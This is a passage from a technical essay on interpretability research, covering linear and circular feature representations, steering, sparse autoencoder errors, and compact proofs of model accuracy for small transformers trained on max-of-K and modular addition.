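Linear methods also fail on some relations. Park and colleagues found directions for gender, plurals and translation in Llama 2 7B, but not for the relation between a part and its whole. Merullo and colleagues tested whether an affine map can turn the activation for one member of a pair into the activation for the other. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, this worked for relations whose members often occur together in the training data, such as country and capital, but not for rarer pairings such as company and chief executive. Even the results for word-vector analogies depend on the test.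 GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75% of the analogies in one benchmark and less than 30% in a larger one.

### Steering and features found at scale

A probe only reads activations, whereas in steering, researchers add a vector to them during the forward pass and observe how the output changes. Lee and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues, who used this method on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, OPT and Llama 3 8B to make text more positive or less toxic. Agarwal and colleagues tested probes and steering for six behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination. In their 28-layer model, both worked best at layer 15.

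Park and colleagues' argument, which connects directions to word probabilities, applies to the final layer. But experiments usually find the clearest linear features in the middle of the network, and most of the nonlinear representations in Lee and colleagues' survey come from the final layer. Lee and colleagues list the reason for this mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem.

SAEs don't need labels, so they can find features that nobody thought to look for. Early SAEs on Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, found features such as one for words beginning with "w". In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, security vulnerabilities in code, deception and sycophancy. When they increased the activation of the bridge latent, the model's answers shifted to the subject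 of the bridge.

The bridge latent is strong evidence that at least some features of a large model are single directions that affect its behaviour. It is less informative about the rest of the activation, because an SAE can represent an activation only as a sum of directions. If the network stored something in another way, the SAE would either approximate it with several directions or leave it in the reconstruction error.

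### Days and months on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known challenge to the view that features are one-dimensional. The paper aims to distinguish a true multidimensional feature from several simpler features that happen to lie in the same plane. It calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent (as latitude and longitude roughly are) or that never occur together (such as dog breeds). Any other feature is irreducible.

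To find candidates, they grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, this revealed circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each in the correct order. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th by irreducibility score.

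They then tested whether models use these circles, with 49 prompts about days, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 about months.

| Model | Days correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues changed the day represented inside the network. They fitted a two-dimensional linear probe that mapped the activation at the word "Monday" to a point on a circle. They moved this point to the position for another day, such as Thursday, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts, so that the rest carried no information about the original day.

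In early layers, changing the point on the circle shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a Thursday prompt. In layer 8 of Mistral, the score for the original answer minus the score for the new one averaged −2.58, which corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of the new answer. Using the plane from the SAE instead of the fitted one gave −2.01, or about 7 to 1. For points placed at arbitrary positions inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

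These experiments show that the circle determines which day the model works with, but not that the model adds two days by rotating around it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examined this step in Llama-3.1-8B, using questions such as "what month is six months after August?". It found the circle at the word for the month. At the last token, the MLP of layer 18 combines the month with the number, but probes found no reliable circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

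Layer 18 computes ordinary addition. To find the month six months after August (month 8), the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and only later converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying part of the activation from a months question into an ordinary addition problem. The model then gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. Even for questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied activation often contained the right sum, in this case 30.

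They traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP's neurons. Switching these off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the MLP reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons also use circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. On the circle with period 10, for example, 4 and 14 share a position.

So the month circle carries the input to the computation, but Llama-3.1-8B does the addition in a different structure. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and caution that others may work differently.

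### Is a circle linear?

Defenders of the hypothesis reply that a circle lies in a two-dimensional linear subspace, so the representation is still linear. Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in this sense, and say that their title refers to the claim that every feature has one dimension.

The reply is correct for the additive version of the hypothesis. If day $j$ sits at angle $\theta_j$, the activation is

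$$a = \cos\theta_j\,w_1 + \sin\theta_j\,w_2 + \text{other features},$$

which even has the form of the original one-dimensional definition. But the two features would then be the cosine and the sine of the weekday. Neither makes sense alone, and they are not independent, since a cosine of 0.62 leaves only 0.78 and −0.78 as possible sines. To save the one-dimensional version this way, one has to accept features that people would hardly recognise as properties of the text.

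One could instead keep "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on as seven yes-or-no features. If the days are equally spaced points on a circle, a straight line can separate any day from the other six, so a linear classifier can detect each one. But reading the values accurately is harder. The best affine readout for "Tuesday" gives about 0.6 on Tuesday, where the correct value is 1, and about 0.4 on Monday and Wednesday, where it is 0. The seven features are therefore linearly accessible only if one tolerates errors of about 0.4.

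The claim that the seven days lie in a linear subspace also rules out very little, because any seven vectors span at most seven dimensions. The reply is testable only if it includes the claim that other information in the activation adds to the representation of the day without distorting it.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tests this, although its main question was whether the circle is continuous. Gupta et al. ran 16-token web page excerpts, each ending in the name of a day, through Llama-3.1-8B. In the plane of the circle, the activations for the same day were widely scattered, typically by 0.65 times the circle's radius. When they replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of that excerpt's seven activations, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii. The context had mostly shifted all seven days by the same vector,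 without rotating them. This is roughly what one would expect if the activation were the sum of a context vector and a day vector, though the remaining scatter shows that the sum is not exact.

Gupta and colleagues' results also weaken the case for treating the circle as a single feature. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards the previous day, and "very late" moved it towards the next, which suggested that the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shifts with clock times, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far along a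 separate early–late direction, outside the circle's plane, changed the prediction by one to two hours. Time of day therefore seems to have its own direction, which is added to the representation of the day.

The gaps between days also do not seem to represent uncertainty. For prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation stayed at an angle close to one of the two days and moved towards the centre as the prompt became less definite. When the prompt gave both days equal weight, the distance from the centre was 21 to 27% smaller than when it was definite about one. This can be read as seven directions, each with its own strength, that happen to share a plane, which would make the days more like one-dimensional features.

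The circle also responds unevenly to steering. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation around it in equal steps at layer 2, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. The change was smoother at layer 28, which may explain why an earlier study that steered near the output found a continuous circle. The stepwise response is consistent with seven separate states, but the evidence is indirect because researchers do not fully understand why some regions of activation space are less sensitive than others. Weekdays are also discrete, so continuous properties such as colour or temperature might behave differently.

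A circle can arise even in a model whose features are all one-dimensional by construction. Prieto and colleagues found the circle of months in such a model, the word-list model, whose encoder gave each of 10,000 words a single direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. A linear decoder recovered the months with an $R^2$ of 0.98, meaning that it explained 98% of their variance.

The circle helps the model because related words often appear together. A passage containing "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas", so if the directions for the two words overlap, the interference from one improves the reading of the other. The same effect makes some features hard to read when related features are absent. The model reconstructed "Beatles" with an $R^2$ above 0.5 in real passages but close to zero when it was the only word in the input.

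In a version with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words passed a test for linear decoding at a threshold of 0.5, while another 4,073 reached the threshold only with a nonlinear decoder. The model represented all of these words as sums of directions. Linear representation can therefore hold for thousands of features that fail linear accessibility.

### Sequences stored by magnitude

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) present a more serious counterexample in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), recurrent networks whose memory is a single vector, to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. All the networks learned the task, with accuracies from 95% for the smallest to 100% for the larger ones.

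If the network's memory is linear in the expected way, each position in the sequence should have its own subspace. Csordás and colleagues searched for such subspaces, replaced their contents with those from another sequence, and checked whether the network then repeated the corresponding mixture of the two sequences. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens. Neither approach worked for the smallest networks.

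In these networks, the position determines the size of a token's vector instead of its direction. In a simplified version with three positions, the network stores the sequence c, a, d as

$$h = e_c + 0.1\,e_a + 0.01\,e_d,$$

where $e_c$ is the vector for the token c. The largest term dominates, so the network outputs c. It then receives c as its next input, removes $e_c$ from the memory, and can read a. Csordás and colleagues call these "onion representations" because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

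They tested the idea by changing one token at a time. To replace $a$ with $b$ in the second position, they added $e_b - e_a$, scaled by a factor learned for that position. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the network then repeated the intended sequence.

| Size of the memory vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
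| Subspace for each pair of tokens | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Scaled token vectors | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

With 64 dimensions, the scaled vectors worked in 87% of cases, but in 21% when Csordás and colleagues fixed the main parameters of the scaling. Lack of space is a plausible reason for the strategy, because one direction for each token at each position would take roughly 300 directions, while the magnitude code needs 30.

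This breaks the rule that scaling a vector changes only the strength of its feature, since multiplying $e_a$ by 0.1 moves the token to another position. Whether it refutes linear representation depends on the definition. If "a in the first position" and "a in the second position" are treated as separate features with parallel vectors of different lengths, the memory is still a sum of feature vectors, which satisfies the definition of Garg, Kleinberg and Peng. But linear accessibility fails. When Csordás and colleagues trained probes to read the whole sequence at once, neither a linear probe nor one with a hidden layer succeeded. The probes that worked had to decode the tokens one after another.

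It is unclear how far the result applies to language models. The larger GRUs had separate subspaces, and the magnitude code suits a task in which the network reads its memory in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn something similar, because transformers also have to fit many features into a limited residual stream, but did not test this.

### What probes and steering can miss

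Lee and colleagues distinguish between whether a feature is linearly readable from an activation and whether later layers use it, which researchers often conflate. A probe can establish only that the feature is readable. GPT-2 represents days and months in clear circles, but its accuracy on the day questions is close to the one in seven expected from guessing.

A probe may also learn the task itself instead of finding information already present in the activations. In a space with $d$ dimensions, a linear classifier can fit any labels on $d + 1$ points in general position. With activations of 4,096 numbers, it could perfectly separate 4,097 examples with random labels. Testing on new data catches this simple kind of overfitting. As a further check, Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same probe on an artificial control task and comparing its accuracy on the two tasks. A linear probe's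 failure is also ambiguous, because a nonlinear probe may recover more. White and colleagues recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately with a nonlinear probe than with comparable linear ones, in several languages.

Steering does test whether a change to the activation affects the output, but it may not identify the reason. Suppose a researcher wants a direction for politeness and subtracts the average activation for rude texts from the average for polite ones. If the polite texts are also more formal, the difference might be

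$$v = 1.0\,w_{polite} + 0.8\,w_{formal}.$$

Suppose later layers respond only to $w_{formal}$, not to $w_{polite}$. Adding $v$ still makes the output sound more polite, because formal language usually sounds polite. The researcher would conclude that the model uses a politeness direction, when it only uses a formality direction correlated with politeness in the data.

In the GRU experiments, an intervention worked even though it assumed the wrong representation. The scaled token vectors changed the output correctly in 94% of cases in the largest networks, although these networks have a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues think the scaling could imitate the effect of those subspaces closely enough for the intervention to work. Without the subspace test, one might have concluded that the large networks also stored positions by magnitude.

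The strength of the intervention also matters. Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge their number circles tenfold to steer Llama's answers, and they infer that these features alone may not fully override later computation. Such a large change can also push the activation outside its normal range, where the network's response is weaker evidence of its ordinary behaviour.

### Errors that remain in larger dictionaries

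SAEs leave part of the activation unexplained, which Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs Smith and Max Tegmark call "dark matter" in the title of a 2025 paper. Some of this error can persist as the dictionary grows even when every feature is perfectly linear, so a persistent error does not by itself show that the network stores something other than a sum of directions.

Consider an artificial network with 1,000 features at right angles, of which 100 are active at a time, each at strength 1. The activation then has a length of $\sqrt{100} = 10$. Suppose an SAE has learned all 1,000 directions correctly and uses the usual sparsity penalty with $\lambda = 0.2$. The penalty makes each active latent too small by $\lambda/2 = 0.1$, so the reconstruction error is

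$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.1^2} = 1,$$

or 10% of the length of the activation. The dictionary is already complete, so the error comes entirely from the penalty.

An SAE that allows only 40 active latents can represent 40 of the 100 active features exactly, but the other 60 leave an error of $\sqrt{60}$, about 7.7. A bigger dictionary can reduce this error only by including latents for combinations of features. With one latent for each of the 499,500 possible pairs, 40 latents could cover 80 features, and the error would fall to about 4.5. The dictionary would then be about 500 times as large, its latents would no longer correspond to single features, and the SAE would still miss a fifth of the active features.

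Rare features also add to the error, because a feature that appears once in a million tokens contributes almost nothing to the average loss, so training is unlikely to assign it a latent. A larger dictionary may include that feature but still miss rarer ones. Superposition causes further errors because the encoder, with one linear map and a ReLU, cannot always distinguish active features from interference. A curved feature also leaves an error, which shrinks as the dictionary adds directions along the curve. Measuring the size of the error at one layer does not show which of these causes produced it.

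The size of the reconstruction error is also a poor guide to how much the error matters. Suppose the SAE misses a vector of length 1, and a neuron in the next MLP has an input of 0.8 and a weight row of length 1. If the missing vector is at right angles to the row, the neuron's input does not change. If it points in the same direction as the row, the input falls to −0.2 and ReLU switches the neuron off. Both cases have the same reconstruction error, so telling them apart requires following the error through the next layer's weights.

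## Compact proofs as a measure of understanding

A compact proof traces such errors through the model's weights and adds up their worst-case effects. This gives a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy, and researchers can judge an explanation by how strong a guarantee it leads to. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed the method and tested it on transformers small enough to check exhaustively.

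### The theorem and the program

Let $\mathcal M$ be the model and $\mathcal D$ a probability distribution over pairs of an input $x$ and its correct answer $l$. A scoring function $f$ rates each output. For accuracy, $f$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The theorem states a lower bound $b$ on the average score:

$$\mathbb E_{(l,x)\sim\mathcal D}\big[f(l,\mathcal M(x))\big] \geq b.$$

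If $f$ is the negative of the loss, the same theorem puts an upper limit on the loss.

The proof consists of a program $C$, a mathematical argument $Q$ and a record of one run. The program takes any set of weights for the given architecture and returns a number. The argument shows that this number is never too high:

$$C(\mathcal M') \leq \mathbb E_{(l,x)\sim\mathcal D}\big[f(l,\mathcal M'(x))\big] \quad \text{for every model } \mathcal M'.$$

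Running $C$ on the actual weights then gives $b$, and the record of this run completes the proof.

$Q$ covers every possible set of weights, so it does not depend on anyone having understood the model correctly. Researchers use their understanding only to design $C$, so a mistaken explanation leads to a weak bound but never to a false theorem. For example, suppose they understand one part of a model and think that the rest hardly matters. $C$ computes from the weights that the understood part always gives the correct answer a lead of at least 5 points. The rest adds $w \cdot x$ to this lead, where $x$ has length at most 1, so it can reduce the lead by at most $\lVert w\rVert$. $C$ returns 1 if $\lVert w\rVert$ is below 5 and 0 otherwise. If $\lVert w\rVert$ is 2, the model is provably always right. If it is 7, the bound is 0, even if $w \cdot x$ never falls below −1.

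The theorem is about exact real arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Gross and colleagues left bounding the resulting errors to future work, though they expect existing methods to handle it.

### Length and tightness

Gross and colleagues judge a proof by its length and its tightness. They measure length by the computation needed to run $C$, and leave out $Q$ because it is far shorter than the list of a realistic model's weights. They count floating-point operations and work out how the computation grows with the size of the model and its input, but they don't count the effort of finding the explanation. Tightness is the ratio of $b$ to the true accuracy.

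A proof must be judged on both the compute it takes and the tightness of its bound, because either is easy to achieve alone. Anyone can prove that accuracy is at least 0 without looking at the model, but this bound is vacuous. A brute-force proof runs the model on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most compute. One can also run the model on some of the inputs and count the rest as failures. If the model is run on a quarter of the inputs and answers them all correctly, the bound is 0.25 for a quarter of the compute.

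This kind of partial testing requires no understanding, so it sets the baseline that an explanation has to beat. If knowing how the model works allows a bound of 0.9 with a thousandth of the compute that brute force needs, the explanation has captured something that holds across many inputs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a survey of criteria for interpretability research, treats the two scales as tests of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. It also notes that the method can evaluate explanations from any source, though the method does not produce explanations itself.

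### A model that finds the largest number

In the max-of-K task, a model reads $K$ numbers and must output the largest. Gross and colleagues mainly used four integers from 0 to 63, which gives $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, equally likely inputs. They trained 151 transformers from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of all possible inputs. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all inputs.

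Each model has one layer with a single attention head, no MLP and a residual stream of 32 dimensions. It gives its answer at the last position. If we ignore the order of the numbers, its scores for the 64 possible answers are

$$\text{scores} = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i) + u(t_{last}),$$

where $t_i$ is the number at position $i$, $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight it receives from the last position, and $v(t)$ lists the scores the head adds when it attends to $t$. The last term is the direct path, the effect of the last number through the residual stream without the head.

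A 64-by-64 table determines the attention, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number that could receive attention. Gross and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split the table into a sum of simple patterns, each the product of a row list and a column list. The strongest pattern was about 600 times as strong as the second. Its row list was almost constant, and its column list rose steadily with the number. So the model attends to larger numbers whatever the last number is, and it represents size along one direction, which makes size close to what Prieto and colleagues call a value-coding feature.

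The attention score rises by about 1.24 when a number increases by 1, so each number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller integer. For the sequence 10, 3, 12, 9, the head gives about 90% of its attention to 12, 8% to 10, 2% to 9 and almost none to 3. It then copies what it attends to, since $v(t)$ gives the highest score to $t$ itself for all but the six or seven smallest numbers. The order of the numbers and the direct path have little influence. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of order on attention, average accuracy changed from 99.92% to 99.93%.

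### Shortening the proof step by step

The brute-force proof takes about $2^{47}$ operations, or 140 trillion. The first shortcut uses the fact that an attention head computes a weighted average. If the model is right on both [10, 10, 12, 9] and [3, 3, 12, 9], we can show without running the model that it is also right on [10, 3, 12, 9].

To see why, pick any wrong answer. Let $w_t$ be the unnormalised attention to the number $t$, and let $d_t$ be the amount by which $v(t)$ favours the wrong answer over 12. With $x$ and $y$ in the first two positions, the wrong answer's lead from the head is

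$$L(x,y) = \frac{N + w_xd_x + w_yd_y}{W + w_x + w_y},$$

where $N$ and $W$ collect the terms for 12 and 9. The numerator of $L(x,y)$ is the average of the numerators of $L(x,x)$ and $L(y,y)$, and the same is true of the denominators. $L(x,y)$ therefore lies between $L(x,x)$ and $L(y,y)$. The direct path adds the same amount in all three cases, so if the wrong answer loses on both uniform sequences, it also loses on the mixed one.

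It is therefore enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last and one other. There are on the order of $64^3$ such combinations, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. They account for the order of the numbers in a sequence by assuming the most damaging one. The proof takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees 95.3% accuracy on average. By the same estimates, brute force could check only about four sequences with that many operations.

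The advantage grows with longer inputs. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is $2^{70}$ times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof still guarantees 88.4% and runs in under two minutes. But it requires little insight into the model, since it would work just as well if the head reliably found the largest number in some other way.

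When even $64^3$ combinations are too many, the proof needs the size direction. Attention falls steeply as numbers get smaller, so the program can treat all sufficiently small numbers as one group and combine the worst attention score in the group with the worst output scores. Full attention to a wrong number could favour a wrong answer by about 43 points. The lower attention reduces this to about 13 points for a number one step below the maximum, 1.1 at three steps and 0.3 at four. Copying the maximum usually gives the correct answer a lead of at least 7 points, so a gap of a few steps is enough. The program counts sequences with a closer runner-up, about 6.9% of the total, as failures. Finding the best gap for each case can take longer than the brute-force proof, but only checking the gaps adds to the proof's length.

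A more serious loss comes from taking worst cases separately. Suppose we want the minimum of $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$ without going through all triples. If $f = k(y)$ and $g = -k(y)$, where $k$ ranges from 0 to 10, the sum is always 0, but the separate minima add up to −10. The two terms take their minima at different values of $y$, which cannot happen in reality. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the average of $g$ over $z$, written $\bar g(y)$, into the first term:

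$$\min_{x,y,z}(f+g) \geq \min_{x,y}\big(f(x,y)+\bar g(y)\big) + \min_{y,z}\big(g(y,z)-\bar g(y)\big).$$

In the example, this gives exactly 0. The trick works well when $g$ depends mainly on $y$, so one has to know which variables matter. It raises the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% for about the same number of operations.

The program can also avoid computing the full attention table, a product of several matrices, by computing the size pattern exactly and putting a limit on everything else. The table of main proofs uses $k$ for the number of inputs, $v$ for the 64 possible numbers and $d$ for the 32 dimensions. Its bounds are averages over the 151 models.

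| Proof | Growth of the cost | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $v^{k+1}kd$ | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | $v^3k^2$ | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Small numbers grouped | $v^2k^2 + v^2d$ | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same without the averaging trick | $v^2k^2 + v^2d$ | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Size pattern instead of the full attention table | $v^2k^2 + vd^2 + v^2d$ | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
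| The same, with a simplified direct path | $v^2k^2 + vd^2 + vd + v^2d$ | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% |
| No large matrix products for attention or the direct path | $v^2k^2 + vd + v^2d$ | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% |

In practice, the last three proofs take about as many operations as the one with grouped numbers. They are useful because they process attention, and in two cases the direct path, in ways that would reduce computation in a larger model. The term $v^2d$ remains in all of them because Gross and colleagues found no shortcut for the copying step. They attribute this partly to not fully understanding how the head copies 64 different numbers through only 32 dimensions.

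### Does the score track understanding?

The proofs in the table come from a set of 102 strategies. Two are brute force and the cubic proof. The other 100 each combine one of ten ways to bound the attention error with one of five ways to treat the direct path, with or without the averaging trick. Gross and colleagues developed the explanation on one model and confirmed it on the others. Since $Q$ holds for any weights, they could run every strategy on all 151 models and compare the bounds.

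To measure how much a proof leaves unexplained, they counted the numbers that its program has to compute case by case. Brute force has to compute 64 scores for each of $2^{24}$ inputs, or $2^{30}$ numbers. The cubic proof leaves $2^{14}$, and the shorter ones leave $2^{12}$ or $2^{13}$. Shorter proofs were thus associated with more understanding, but this link is partly built into the measure, because a program that computes fewer numbers case by case will usually also run faster.

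The relation between tightness and faithfulness is less circular. The explanation fits a model better when the model's attention table is closer to a pure size pattern. Among proofs of the same type and length, the bounds were tighter for models that the explanation fit better. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, the fit of the size pattern accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds.

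Across all proofs, however, those that used more understanding had weaker bounds, because researchers used more of their explanation in the shorter proofs, which lose more detail. Comparing two explanations is therefore informative only if their proofs have similar lengths, or if one proof is both shorter and tighter.

A proof can also inform the explanation. For example, replacing the direct path's scores with their average over all last numbers barely changed the bound, which shows that the last number hardly affects those scores. But Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insight into these models.

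### Noise that nobody can summarise

The fall from 61% to 28% in the table comes from what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. The attention table is the product of four matrices, two for the embeddings and one each for the queries and keys. When the researchers removed the strongest one or two patterns from each matrix, the remaining entries looked like random draws from a normal distribution.

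The proof depends on how far this noise can shift the attention scores of two numbers relative to each other. In the most closely studied model, the shift is at most 1.85. On the same scale, one step in size changes the score by about 7, so the noise amounts to about a quarter of a step and rarely affects the answer. Computing the maximum shift exactly requires multiplying the four matrices, which the proof was meant to avoid. Methods that need less computation give much larger upper bounds.

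| How one limits the shift | Limit | In steps of size |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply them into two groups, then assume the worst once | 7.94 | 1.1 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four | 43 | 6 |
| Assume the worst at every multiplication | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the Frobenius norms of the four | 2,732 | 390 |

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It is a little over 10 for each of the embedding matrices and over 4 for each of the others. Multiplying these norms gives an upper bound of 1,932 on the norm of the matrices' product, and the bound on the difference between two entries of that product is $\sqrt2$ times as large. The product's norm is only 12. It would reach the bound only if each matrix acted along a single direction and these directions lined up from one matrix to the next.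 The noise is spread over many directions, so most of it cancels. Nobody has a short argument that it must cancel, so a proof that does not multiply the matrices has to allow for no cancellation.

The guarantee depended heavily on the method. In the same model, assuming the worst case once gave a guaranteed accuracy of 63.5%, while assuming it at every multiplication gave 29.3%. This gap arose with only four matrices in a single layer. Gross and colleagues speculate that many networks have no short, understandable explanation for why small errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, bounds for deep models would quickly become vacuous, even if researchers understood everything that matters.

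### Modular addition as numerical integration

The max-of-K models have no MLP layers, which contain many of a language model's parameters. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to a one-layer transformer whose MLP has 512 ReLU neurons. The model was trained to add two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11, and it gets all 3,481 pairs right. They fixed the attention so that the ReLUs are the only nonlinear step.

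Earlier work by Nanda and colleagues and by Zhong and colleagues had described the inputs and outputs of such MLPs. The model places each number on a few circles, as in the arithmetic circles of the previous section. For the inputs $a$ and $b$, each circle adds a score to every possible answer $c$ in proportion to

$$\left|\cos\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big),$$

where $k$ is the circle's frequency. The second cosine is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. But researchers had established that the MLP produces these scores by running it on every input, which amounts to a brute-force proof.

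Yip and colleagues looked at the individual neurons. Almost every neuron responds mainly to one frequency and has an angle $\phi_i$, its phase. Its effect on the answers has a phase of almost exactly $2\phi_i$. Apart from the common factor $|\cos(k(a-b)/2)|$, the neurons of one frequency together compute

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi_i\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi_i).$$

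This has the form of a sum of boxes under a curve, the usual way to approximate an integral. Each neuron is a box with width $w_i$, and the height is the value of the curve at $\phi_i$. With more and more neurons at evenly spread phases, the sum approaches

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big),$$

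which is exactly the score the model needs.

The proof now only has to bound the difference between the boxes and the curve. The curve's slope never exceeds 2 for any $a$, $b$ and $c$, so a box of width $\delta$ centred on its phase is off by at most $\delta^2/2$. With 100 such boxes of equal width, the total error is at most 0.2 for every input. The real boxes are uneven, but a program can add up their errors in one pass over the neurons, without running the model on any input. Yip and colleagues also add the error from output phases that are not exactly twice the input phases.

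In the main model, the resulting upper bounds on the relative error were 48%, 49%, 54% and 70% for the four frequencies, while the actual errors were between 3% and 5%. The bounds apply to the MLP's output, not to the model's accuracy. A bound below 100% counts as non-vacuous here, but an MLP output that could be off by half its typical size does not guarantee a correct answer.

They trained 150 more models to see whether the explanation was general. In 100 of the 151 models, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output. For 82% of the frequencies in these models, the actual errors were below 10%. The explanation gave this group a median limit of 40%, about half the naive limit of 85%, which doesn't use the boxes.

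Most of the remaining slack comes from the uneven spacing of the boxes. The sum is too high where boxes crowd together and too low where they are sparse. Neighbouring errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues know no efficient way to compute by how much. Structureless noise causes a more severe version of this problem.

Their analysis also solved a puzzle about these models. The formula above predicts almost no score when $\cos(k(a-b)/2)$ is near zero, yet the trained models coped well with such inputs. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to

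$$-\cos\big(k(a-b)\big)\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

When $\cos(k(a-b)/2)$ is zero, $\cos(k(a-b))$ is −1, so the extra term supports the correct answer exactly where the main one fails.

The modular-addition model also gives reason for caution about the linear interaction assumption. $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ equals $x/2 + |x|/2$. The $x/2$ term treats the two input numbers separately, as the assumption requires, but it contributes nothing to the integral for the main frequency. The correct answer comes entirely from the $|x|/2$ term, in which the two numbers interact.

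### Group operations and rival explanations

Modular addition is a group operation, a rule for combining two elements of a set that satisfies a few simple laws. Another group operation combines two reorderings of five objects by doing one after the other, and the result can depend on which comes first. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, reverse-engineered networks trained on such operations and turned their explanation into compact proofs. They call the mechanism a "ρ-set circuit", where ρ is a way of writing the elements of a group as matrices.

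*Interactions between crosscoder features* reports that earlier work on both modular addition and group operations produced non-vacuous proofs, and that more detailed explanations led to better bounds. This is the strongest evidence so far that compact proofs can be used to choose between explanations that all look plausible.

The modular-addition model shows why a proof can measure understanding. Suppose we explain the model only by noting that each neuron has a single frequency and that its output phase is twice its input phase. This is true of the trained model, but it would also be true of a network whose neurons all had the same phase. That network would have only one distinct box, so its sum would approximate the integral poorly. A proof that used only this explanation would have to cover the bad network as well, so its bound would be weak. Adding the fact that the phases are spread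 evenly excludes the bad network and improves the bound, because the explanation now accounts for the model's success.

### Worst cases and typical cases

A weak bound is harder to interpret than a strong one, because it may mean either that researchers have misunderstood the model or that they understand it well but cannot rule out an unlikely combination of small errors. Suppose the correct answer leads by 9 points, and ten components that the explanation leaves out each add or subtract 1 point. If all ten subtract, the answer is wrong, so a worst-case proof counts the input as a failure. If their signs are as independent as coin flips, all ten subtract in one of 1,024 cases.

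Gross and colleagues respond that difficulties in writing proofs are difficulties in understanding networks. In their view, an explanation is incomplete if nobody can say why the ten components don't all subtract at once. This is reasonable if a reason exists and researchers have not found it yet. But they also suspect that noise often has no short explanation, which makes their response less convincing, because researchers would then score lower for failing to find something that doesn't exist. The method could still rank explanations of the same model, but we could infer little from a low bound alone about how well anyone understands it.

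Testing a model on a random sample is enough to estimate its accuracy. With 10,000 random inputs, the measured accuracy overstates the true one by more than 1.5 percentage points in at most 1% of samples, however large the model is. No existing compact proof gives a bound nearly this tight for a language model. But sampling treats the model as a black box, so it doesn't measure how good an explanation of the model is. It can also miss rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a million, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including a failure.

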